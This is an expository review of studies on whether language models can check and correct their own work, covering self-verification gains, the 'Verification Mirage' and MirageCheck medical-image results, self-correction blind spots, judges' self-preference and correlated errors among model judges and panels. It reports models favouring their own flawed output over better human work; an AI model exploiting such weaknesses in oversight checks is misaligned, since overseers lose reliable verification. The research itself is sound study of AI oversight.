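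These results seem to conflict with *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which found that larger models benefited more from checking themselves. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and scored them. The team kept the high-scoring answers and measured how much more accurate they were than the full set.

On GSM8K and MATH, the relative gain rose steadily with the computation used in a model's initial training, at least when the model reasoned before giving a score out of ten. The relative gain is roughly the gain divided by the room left for improvement. Going from 60% to 70% closes a quarter of the distance to a perfect score, and so does going from 90% to 92.5%. The gain in percentage points showed no such trend. In one set of results for Qwen2 models, it was 0.6 points for the smallest model, 2.8 for the next, and about 2 for the two largest.

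The two studies also tested different kinds of model. Song and colleagues used only base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions or reason at length. Lu and colleagues found that older model families gained more from self-verification than Qwen3 and DeepSeek did. Perhaps more initial training makes a model better at checking, while later training in reasoning leads it to do much of that checking as it produces its first answer. This would reconcile the findings, but neither team tested it directly. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models in the same family were not consistently better at verifying their own work.

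The studies agree that self-checking helps little with factual questions. Qwen2 models of every size gained less than one percentage point from checking their answers to trivia questions. On 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, the share of correct answers rose from 8.8% to about 26% when Qwen2 72B selected among its own solutions, but the smaller Qwen2 models gained nothing. Although a 4 × 4 grid is simple to check, the smaller models apparently couldn't do so reliably enough to benefit.

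Song and colleagues also trained Qwen1.5 models in repeated rounds on the GSM8K answers the models had approved. The gain fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in small and large models.

### Checking within a single response

If reasoning models already check their work, separately asking them to check it may miss most of their ability to correct themselves. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They let a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, had another model insert a mistake, such as changing 1.5 to 15, and then let the first model continue as if it had written the mistake itself. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent.

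| Model | Undisturbed | After an inserted error |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 |

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, recovered almost completely, and the two largest ordinary models often did too. In one problem, Eliza earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 calculated the wrong rate, then cited the 1.2 in the problem and corrected it. This mistake was fairly easy to find because it contradicts the question. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their inserted errors may be easier to detect than mistakes a model would make by itself.

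Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied models' own mistakes in *First Try Matters*. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and used another model to find every point where a solution reached a possible answer but then continued. More than 90% of these continuations left the answer unchanged or still right, and mostly fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Accuracy rose by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points between the first possible answer and the final one, although the extra reasoning used 17% to 48% of all tokens.

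The checking helped, but only a little. The count leaves out mistakes that a model fixed before it first reached an answer, which is when a model in the inserted-error test would usually have to recover. Both findings can therefore be true, because reasoning models may catch many mistakes along the way and still rarely change an answer once they have reached it. They also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones, where they had more mistakes to find.

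Kang and colleagues found a further benefit from such passages in training data. They fine-tuned two small models on solutions that continued for different lengths after the first answer. Models trained on the longest versions scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest, but nearly all of the difference came from better first answers. The extra text apparently made the models better at solving problems rather than at correcting themselves.

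### Which starting point?

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests 11 correction methods on a benchmark called CorrectBench, and is the large comparison most favourable to self-correction. The table gives average accuracy in percent across several models, for methods that use no outside tools. In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes and answers questions that test its first answer.

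| Method | GSM8K | MATH | AQuA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 86.5 | 75.1 | 61.2 | 18.6 |
| Chain of thought | 92.0 | 72.6 | 60.2 | 16.5 |
| Self-Refine | 91.7 | 81.8 | 69.5 | 40.7 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 92.2 | 79.3 | 71.1 | 37.4 |
| Reflexion without tools | 67.6 | 65.0 | 48.3 | 19.3 |

The largest gains are on GPQA, a set of expert science questions with four options each, but the first answers there scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. Much of the improvement could have come from a second attempt that merely got the models to state a valid option. On GSM8K, the two best correction methods did no better than a plain chain of thought. On MATH and AQuA, however, a chain of thought didn't help, and both methods gained between 4 and 10 points. These are decent results, though they come from only about 100 questions per dataset, and the methods use more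 computation than a single answer.

Tie and colleagues also counted corrections and new mistakes on three hard datasets. With Chain-of-Verification, Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and made 7.5% of its right ones wrong. By Zhang's formula, those rates would raise accuracy if the model started below about 84% and lower it above that. This helps explain why correction added little to the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, which already scored 95% on GSM8K and 85% on MATH.

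### Measurements from 2026

The newest results are much better than GPT-4's on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to reconsider their answers without outside help. One task was SAT, which requires assigning true or false to each variable so that every condition in a list holds. Another was multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The table gives percentages of all questions. "Gemini Pro" means Gemini 3 Pro Preview on SAT and Gemini 2.5 Pro on HLE.

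| Model | SAT, first | SAT, revised | HLE, first | HLE, revised | HLE, repaired | HLE, spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 13.5 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 | 16.5 | 23.5 | 15.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 | 100.0 | 34.2 | 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

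On SAT problems, revision helped every model and turned a right answer into a wrong one on at most 2.1% of them. GPT-4 had rejected nearly every correct graph colouring, which is about as easy to check as a SAT solution, so models have improved at this kind of self-checking.

On HLE, the totals also rose, but the changes look much less like deliberate correction. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 11% of the questions right at first, then changed more than three quarters of those answers to wrong ones, while correcting a slightly larger number of its wrong answers. A model that simply chose again could produce a similar pattern. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with a vote over several fresh answers, so some of the gains may come from the extra computation. On a different set of hard reasoning tasks, they found that models gained more where answers were easier to verify.

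Finding errors in longer work remains difficult. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then had the same model review them. Opus did about equally well in the session where it had written the work and in a new one. Two separate reviews in new sessions together found only 42.7% of the errors. These figures are rough because Song excluded one run whose origin was doubtful and had no raw output for the other reviews by Opus. The planted errors also weren't Opus's own mistakes.

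Mathematical proofs are harder to check than SAT assignments because the verifier has to judge every step. Simply asking a strong model to check a proof may not be enough. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), GPT-5.4 repeatedly approved some invalid proofs when given only this request, and it also rejected valid ones. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that accuracy depended on the wording of the prompt for every model tested. Training can also help, and *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports large improvements even in small models.

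The best result for checking by closely related models comes from *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes a system for olympiad problems built on NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Different versions of the same model judged each proof many times, and the system accepted only proofs that passed a very strict threshold. An independent jury gave full marks to 23 of the 25 proofs the system accepted. Lowering the threshold to 14 favourable verdicts out of 16 raised the false acceptance rate from about 1% to 17% on a set of 300 proofs chosen to include many difficult cases. The published rates imply that about 120 of those proofs were correct and that the strict threshold rejected roughly 100 of them. Rejecting so many correct proofs is reasonable for a system that can keep writing new ones, but not for a user who has one answer and wants to know whether it is right.

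## Why does a model accept its own mistakes?

We can't tell from a verdict alone why a verifier gave it. In the wire problem, a model that multiplied 4 by 6 might later accept its answer of 24 for at least four reasons, and we would need a different test for each.

- It may be lenient and approve most answers, whoever wrote them. Researchers can test this by giving it right and wrong answers from several models and counting how many of each it accepts.
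- Seeing the number 24 may lead it to look for reasons why 24 is right, an effect known as anchoring. Hiding the answer and having the model solve the problem again removes this influence.
- The text may seem good because it resembles what the model itself would write. To test for this kind of favouritism, researchers can compare the model's text with equally good text from other sources, or attach a false label saying who wrote it.
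- The model may make the same mistake twice, because it misreads the question both times or lacks a fact that it needs. If so, a fresh attempt should often end in the same wrong answer.

Several of these causes can operate at once, and the right fix depends on which one dominates. A stricter instruction might make a verifier less lenient, but it wouldn't supply a fact the verifier doesn't have.

### Wrong answers about medical images

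*Verification Mirage*, the study in which six models favoured their own wrong answers about medical images, tested most of these explanations. The models were small open vision-language models with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights. Each model gave short answers to questions from five medical datasets. It then judged each answer in a context that included the image, the question and the proposed answer but not the earlier exchange.

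On average, the verifiers accepted 71.0% of wrong answers. They also accepted about 81% of right ones, as inferred from the published averages, so their approval was only weak evidence that an answer was right. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, they accepted wrong answers more often than they rejected right ones.

Even the strictest of the six, Microsoft's Phi-4, was lenient in a further test. The test used 255 questions to which Phi-4 had given two different answers. Asked to judge each answer separately, it approved both in 187 cases. For 68 of the questions the two answers were "yes" and "no", and Phi-4 approved both 63 times. It was probably less sure than usual about all 255 questions, because it had already contradicted itself on them.

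When the team replaced each image with the most similar other one from the same dataset, the models also still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70.4% of the correct ones. A similar image may show the same condition, so this doesn't prove that the models ignored the images. But a model that relied on details of the image should have rejected more of these answers after the swap.

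The 71.0% figure probably overstates the problem outside medical images. In a smaller comparison, five models accepted wrong answers at rates 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on everyday ones. Models aren't always lenient, either. GPT-4 rejected nearly all the correct graph colourings that Stechly and colleagues showed it.

### Its own errors and other models' errors

Leniency alone would make a verifier accept other models' errors as readily as its own. To compare fairly how often it accepts each, researchers also have to allow for errors that are hard for anyone to spot. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted faults in written explanations of moral judgments. Human readers noticed a contradiction 69% of the time but a missing step only 39% of the time, and models had the same difficulty. If a model's errors were mostly missing steps,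 any verifier would therefore accept many of them.

In *Verification Mirage*, all six models judged the same 20,394 wrong answers without being told which model had written them. A statistical model then estimated how lenient each verifier was and how readily verifiers accepted each solver's errors. If a model accepted its own wrong answers more often than these two factors predicted, the excess counted as an own-error effect.

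The team expressed this effect as an odds ratio. The odds of acceptance are the number of answers accepted divided by the number rejected. A verifier that accepts 60 of 100 wrong answers has odds of 60/40, or 1.5, and one that accepts 80 has odds of 80/20, or 4. The odds ratio between them is 4/1.5, or about 2.7, even though the second verifier accepts only a third more wrong answers. A ratio of 1 would mean it made no difference who wrote the answer.

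The six ratios ranged from 2.32 for Lingshu to 8.53 for Google's MedGemma, both medical models. A verifier that accepts 60% of comparable errors from other models would accept about 78% of its own at the lowest ratio and about 93% at the highest. All six effects were far too large to be due to chance.

A model might favour all of its own answers, including the right ones. The team therefore repeated the comparison with 1,200 answers, half of them right. On average, verifiers accepted their own right answers about 10 percentage points more often than other models' right answers, and their own wrong answers about 18 points more often than other models' wrong answers. This 7.1-point difference came mainly from three of the six models. It was 26 points for one of them, Google's Gemma 4, and the average would be about 3 without that model. So the evidence that models favour their own wrong answers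 more than their own right ones is fairly weak.

A model could accept its own right answers more often without favouring its own work. It is likely to approve an answer that it would give itself, and it would repeat its own answers more often than it would give another model's. This would raise its acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The answers were also short, which left little style for a model to recognise.

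### Solving the problem again

In the most informative test, each model answered again in a fresh context that contained only the image and the question, not the original answer. When the original answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it 79.0% of the time. In a more detailed count of 1,503 wrong answers, 75.7% of the new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it, 16.0% were wrong in another way or unclear, and 8.3% were right.

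The same misperception or gap in knowledge most likely produced both the original errors and the repeated ones. Anchoring can't explain the repetition, because the model wasn't shown its first answer. Leniency and a preference for familiar text can't explain it either, because the model had no answer to approve. On yes-or-no questions, a model that guessed at random the second time would correct half of its mistakes, but these models corrected only 13.9%.

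Hiding the answer therefore doesn't make a check independent. When the team's only check was whether the model's fresh answer agreed with the hidden one, the models accepted roughly 90% of wrong answers. That is worse than asking them whether the answer was right.

The team tested whether the models lacked a particular observation by supplying it. The questions asked whether an object's centre was left or right of the middle of an image, or above or below it. Without help, five models judged a proposed answer correctly in 48.3% of attempts. Adding the coordinate that settled the question raised this to 57.3%, while adding the other coordinate, which was true but irrelevant, lowered it to 44.3%. With the relevant coordinate in the prompt, the question needs only a comparison of two numbers, so models that still failed so often must have had trouble using the evidence as well as reading it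 from the image.

### When verdicts guide the next attempt

Accepting a wrong answer does more harm when the model uses that verdict as feedback. In each round of a five-round feedback loop, a verifier judged a model's current answer, and the model then received the verdict and explanation and answered again. Depending on the dataset, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the initially wrong answers ended both wrong and approved, and only 1.5% to 5.9% became right. Average accuracy across all questions fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, because the loop also turned some right answers into wrong ones.

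More rounds couldn't do much to fix this. After the model accepted a wrong answer, the next prompt included a statement that the answer was correct and an explanation supporting it, which the model hadn't had in the first round.

### MirageCheck

The team's remedy, MirageCheck, replaces the general question "Is this right?" with a question about one visible detail. It rechecks only answers that passed the ordinary check, and it uses the same model throughout.

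1. In a fresh context, the model answers the original question again without seeing its first answer. This produces a rival answer.
2. The model sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question about what would look different if one were right rather than the other. The team calls this step Contrast.
3. In another fresh context, the model sees the image and the new question but neither answer. It records what it observes, and later steps can't change this record. This is the Measure step.
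4. In the last step, Bind, the model sees the record and the two answers in random order, without knowing which came first. It picks the answer that the record supports. The approval stands only if this is the original answer.

Suppose the model first answers that a chest X-ray shows fluid around a lung, and the rival answer is that it doesn't. The neutral question might be whether the lower corner of the lung looks sharp or blunted, since fluid tends to blunt it. The model can then describe the corner without defending either answer. The rival answer serves only to identify what to look for and doesn't count as a vote.

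Averaged over the six models, MirageCheck lowered the false acceptance rate from 71.0% to about 45%. It also lowered the acceptance rate for right answers, from about 81% to 64% by the published averages. The gap between the two rates, which measures how well the check separates right answers from wrong ones, grew from about 10 points to 20. That is an improvement, but a verifier that accepts nearly half of wrong answers is still a poor safeguard for medical questions.

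The best existing method in the comparison had the model describe relevant findings before it saw the proposed answer. MirageCheck's false acceptance rate was 14.6 points lower than this method's in the paper's results by model, and 19.4 points lower in its results by dataset. The two figures should match but don't, so the smaller one is safer to use.

On PMC-VQA, a dataset of images from medical papers, MirageCheck reduced false acceptance from 72.5% to 40.3%, but the share of right answers it rejected rose from 14.8% to 31.4%. Withdrawing approval whenever a fresh answer disagreed with the first one reduced false acceptance only to 64.9% and rejected 18.7% of right answers. The questions about visible details therefore reduced false acceptance much more than checking for disagreement alone.

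MirageCheck also needed about nine requests to the model for each answer, but the extra computation doesn't explain its advantage. In a test on two datasets, a majority vote over nine ordinary checks accepted 76.0% of wrong answers, compared with 55.8% for MirageCheck.

In the five-round loop, MirageCheck prevented harm but did little to correct mistakes. Average accuracy ended at 41.3%, almost exactly where it began. The share of initially wrong answers that got at least one false approval fell from 87.7% to 42.7%, but it rose on three of the five datasets for MedGemma, which also had the strongest own-error effect. MirageCheck relies on disagreement between a model's answers, so it does little to catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

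### Errors a model can correct but doesn't

When a model corrects an error in one setting but not in another, missing knowledge can't be the reason it accepts the error. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compared two such settings in 14 open models that have no separate reasoning stage. In one, the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer or faulty solution. In the other, the same wrong text began the model's own response, and the model had to continue it.

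One question was "What is the answer of 1 + 1?", followed by the statement that the answer is 3. A model corrected the answer to 2 when the statement came from the user, but when the statement was in the model's own response, it ended the response without correcting the error.

There were 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 GSM8K problems with mistakes inserted by a different model, and 448 harder mathematics problems with real errors from solutions written by language models. The table gives the average percentage of cases in which the 14 models reached the right answer. In the third column, the word "Wait" followed the error in the model's response.

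| Problems | Error in the model's response | Same error, then "Wait" | Error in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9 | 95.7 | 91.0 |
| GSM8K | 18.3 | 79.6 | 88.1 |
| Harder mathematics | 20.0 | 50.4 | 62.0 |

Tsui calls the gap between the two settings a blind spot and measures it as follows:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's response / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

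A model that corrected its own errors as often as the user's would score 0%, and one that corrected only the user's would score 100%. The average across models and problem sets was 64.5%. This is the average relative drop in models' success rate when the error appeared in their own response, rather than the share of errors they missed.

The blind spot wasn't limited to small models. Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model of 2025, corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors when they came from the user but only 42.7% when they appeared in its own response.

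### Why the word "Wait" helped

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples that developers use to teach models how to respond. In five widely used sets, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however", which often introduce a correction. In two sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. People who write or choose examples usually prefer polished answers, so their examples seldom include a mistake followed by a correction.

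To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the sets written by reasoning models. The blind spot shrank by 76.0%. On GSM8K, the model's accuracy after an error in its own response rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Its accuracy with errors in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which explains a small part of the reduction in the blind spot. Almost all the training examples weren't about mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than new mathematical facts. Reasoning models, which train on many examples of self-correction, had little or no blind spot.

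Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. The word contains no information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to find many of these errors. But every problem in the benchmark contained an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer. The previous section's figures on revision suggest that such losses could cancel much of the gain.

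Tsui acknowledges that the comparison also can't separate the effect of a text's author from the effect of its position in the conversation. After a user's message, the model starts a new response and can solve the problem from the beginning. But a response that already states an answer looks finished, so the model may be most likely to stop there. "Wait" may have worked mainly because it kept the model writing.

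Tsui found some evidence about the mechanism by shifting two models' internal activity when an error was in their own response towards its state when the error came from the user. The shift was based on the average difference in activity between the two cases. With one setting of this shift, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K errors in its own response rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. "Wait" hardly moved the activity in this direction, so it probably works in another way.

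Most of the errors in the benchmark were not the tested model's own. When Tsui collected mistakes that models had made unaided and presented them as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This is close to the 8.3% that the medical models corrected when they solved the problem again, although the models and tasks were very different. An unused ability to correct errors seems to explain much of the failure on planted errors, which are often easy to spot, but less of the failure on a model's own mistakes. For the rest, the model may lack the knowledge, or presenting the mistake as the user's may not be enough to make it check properly.

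### Preference for its own writing

For tasks with no single right answer, such as summarising an article, developers often have a language model judge which of two texts is better. A model shows self-preference if it rates its own text above others that people consider equally good. Choosing its own text when that text is better doesn't count as self-preference.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, studied whether models favor their own text, using summaries of news articles by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people. To detect bias without human ratings, they compared the probabilities that two models each gave to their own summary being better. If both models judged quality in the same way, these probabilities would add up to 100%. Suppose instead that GPT-4 gives its own summary a 70% probability of being better than Llama 2's,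 while Llama 2 gives its own a 50% probability. The total is then 120%. The real totals also exceeded 100%, so the models can't all have been applying the same standard.

Different standards could still explain why a model prefers its own summaries. A model that rates short summaries highly may write short ones and then prefer them without recognising them as its own. The team therefore tested recognition separately. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those written by GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people 73.5% of the time. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could recognise their own more than 90% of the time. The better a model recognised its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

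This suggests that recognition causes the preference, but Panickssery and colleagues say the correlation doesn't prove it. Training a model to pick its own text when asked who wrote it might also make it pick that text when asked which is better. In another test, the team labelled each summary with its source and sometimes swapped the labels. On one set of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the summary labelled with its own name, but on the other set the labels made no clear difference.

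These models were also inconsistent judges. When the two summaries swapped places in the prompt, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% of the time and Llama 2 89% of the time. The team averaged over both orders to correct for this. The study's exact figures are a poor guide to current models.

More recently, the research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a later round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, six recent models preferred their own output to better human work, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

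That preference can't be good judgment, because the human work was better. The models may have favoured their own writing, or text by language models in general. They may also have failed to see what made the human work better. Hong found that the models struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks, and a model that can't tell which findings matter when writing a report may not notice that someone else chose better ones.

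## Is a different model an independent checker?

If a model tends to accept its own mistakes, having another model check its work helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, and sometimes on the outputs of other companies' models, so the second model may miss many of the same mistakes.

### How often two judges accept the same false claim

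Suppose two judges look at the same false claims. One wrongly accepts a share p1 of them and the other a share p2. If their errors are independent, both judges accept p1 × p2 of the claims. The correlation ρ measures how far the real overlap exceeds that figure. It equals the excess divided by √(p1(1 − p1)) × √(p2(1 − p2)), the product of the standard deviations of the two judges' errors. Rearranging this definition gives the share of false claims that both accept:

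joint acceptance = p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

With error rates of 20%, p1p2 is 0.04 and the square root is 0.16. The two judges therefore both accept 4% of false claims if their errors are independent, 12% if ρ is 0.5, and 20% if ρ is 1. When ρ is 0.5, the second judge catches only 8 of every 20 false claims the first accepts, compared with 16 if their errors were independent.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana point out in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that a more diverse judge can still be a worse choice because it may also be less accurate. Suppose a developer replaces one of the two judges above with a model that accepts 40% of false claims, and the correlation drops from 0.5 to 0.3. Chance overlap rises to 8% and correlation adds about 6%, so joint acceptance increases from 12% to 14%. The correlation would have to fall to about 0.2 to keep joint acceptance at 12%.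 The formula also ignores true claims, so a judge that rejected everything would look perfect.

### How alike are models' mistakes?

Counting how often two models agree is a poor way to measure ρ, because accurate models agree mostly when both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, note that two independent models with 90% accuracy will agree on at least 81% of questions, while for two with 50% accuracy the minimum is 25%. Their own measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

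CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement includes cases where both models pick the same wrong option. With four options per question, chance agreement is about 81% for the accurate pair and 33% for the weaker pair. If the accurate models agree on 90% of questions and the weaker ones on 64%, both pairs score 0.46, so the models' mistakes are about as similar in one pair as in the other. CAPA also uses the probability that a model assigns to each option instead of only its top choice.

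*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues, measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. It uses the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. On HELM, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

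Other things being equal, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture added nearly 8 points on Hugging Face. On HELM, accuracy mattered much more than the company. By the published estimates, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models on HELM, and about 5 points more often on Hugging Face.

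Goel and colleagues found the same trend using a different method. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group that came from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar mistakes, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Part of the correlation between better models' errors may come from the tests. When better models err, they may be more likely to choose wrong options that are close to the truth, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Answer keys also contain errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a science question for which the key lists B and all four models tested answered D. The models may all have made the same mistake, or the key may be wrong. Wrong keys would make accurate models' errors look especially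 correlated, because these models make few real mistakes. Still, a developer who picks the two best available models can't assume that their errors will be more independent than those of two weaker ones.

Shared mistakes also distort grading. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, because the judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. Better models also lost marks for right answers to questions the judge had got wrong.

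Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark 39 models' free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 67% of the time, although Llama was 10 points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. The team says this correlation doesn't establish the cause, but the result suggests that leaving the judge's own model out of a leaderboard isn't enough to remove the bias.

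### Does it help to choose another family?

If models from one company share more errors, pairing models from different companies should reduce the overlap. Gorbett and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with 15 open models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion weights. The models judged fixed claims from five datasets on simple facts, common misconceptions, reading comprehension, whether one text implies another, and the sentiment of film reviews.

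For this comparison, the researchers used probes instead of the models' written answers. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activity for true and false claims, while a logistic probe fits a boundary between the two groups. With mass-mean probes, pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The joint acceptance rate, which is how often both probes accepted a false claim, hardly changed, going from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them. With logistic probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the joint acceptance rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

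Two of the five families had only one model each, so those models could appear only in cross-family pairs. Both were less accurate than average, which made cross-family pairs look worse. The table leaves them out and splits joint acceptance into the two terms of the formula, as percentages of false claims.

| Probe and pairing | Error correlation | Expected by chance | Added by correlation | Joint acceptance |
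|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean, same family | 0.36 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| Mass-mean, different families | 0.30 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 8.9 |
| Logistic, same family | 0.42 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 8.4 |
| Logistic, different families | 0.38 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 8.4 |

About half of the overlap would exist even if the errors were independent, because both judges are often wrong. A modest drop in correlation reduces only the other half. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn far more by testing pairs on labelled examples than by checking which company made them.

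Accuracy also explains why the probes did better than the models' own yes-or-no answers. When the researchers adjusted both methods to label claims true equally often, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims using their answers and 9.1% using mass-mean probes. The probes made fewer errors, but those errors were no less correlated between models than the errors in the answers.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the larger benefit that Lu and colleagues found when a model from another family verified a solver's answers, because judging fixed claims is a different task from checking another model's output. The false claims in a dataset include many that neither model would have produced, whereas a solver's wrong answers are all ones it produced itself. A verifier with similar training may be unusually likely to accept those answers, as the tests of models on their own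 errors suggest. Gorbett and colleagues acknowledge that errors may be more correlated when one model checks another's output, which they did not test.

The comparisons also differ in other ways. Lu and colleagues included models that checked their own work, while Gorbett and colleagues always paired two different models, so some of the benefit may come from simply not using the same model twice. Lu's verifiers also reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, while the probes read a model's activity before it had done any reasoning. It is therefore sensible to check a model's answers with a verifier from another family, but agreement between models from two families does not amount to two independent confirmations of a claim.

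### Errors that contradictions reveal

In their contradiction test, Gorbett and colleagues give both judges a pair of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." If both judges accept both claims, both have accepted the false one, so the test can find shared errors without an answer key.

Suppose two judges see 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of those 10 pairs, they also both accept the true claim, so the contradiction exposes the error. In the other 4, they accept the false claim and reject the true one. These verdicts are consistent, so an observer who didn't know the order of the numbers couldn't tell that they were wrong. The test therefore shows that the judges share errors on at least 6% of the pairs, when the real figure is 10%.

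This minimum is most useful for judges that approve answers too readily, such as the vision model that approved both "yes" and "no" as answers to the same question 63 times out of 68. It is least useful for consistent judges, and training a judge to be consistent can lower the measured minimum without removing any shared errors.

On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false, after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. Contradictions alone could prove only 2% to 11% of these claims false. The method also depends on writing pairs of claims that contradict each other, because if both claims are true, two models that accept both have made no mistake.

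### How many votes is a panel worth?

Developers often take a majority vote among more than two judges. The argument for this goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. This guarantee does not hold when the votes are correlated.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of language models loses in this way. The nine judges came from seven families and included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Kohli converted the average correlation φ between pairs of judges into a number of independent votes, using a formula from survey statistics in which k is the number of judges:

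effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges count as nine independent votes if φ, their average correlation, is 0, and as one if it is 1. On the main test, φ was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

In the main test, MNLI, the judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI is the same task with different sentences. In AlphaNLI the judges choose the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench they choose the better of two responses. For the first three tests, 100 people labeled each question, and Kohli counted the majority label as correct. The table gives accuracy in percent and Kohli's estimate of what the panel would have scored if the same judges had voted independently.

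| Test | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI questions, but they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%.

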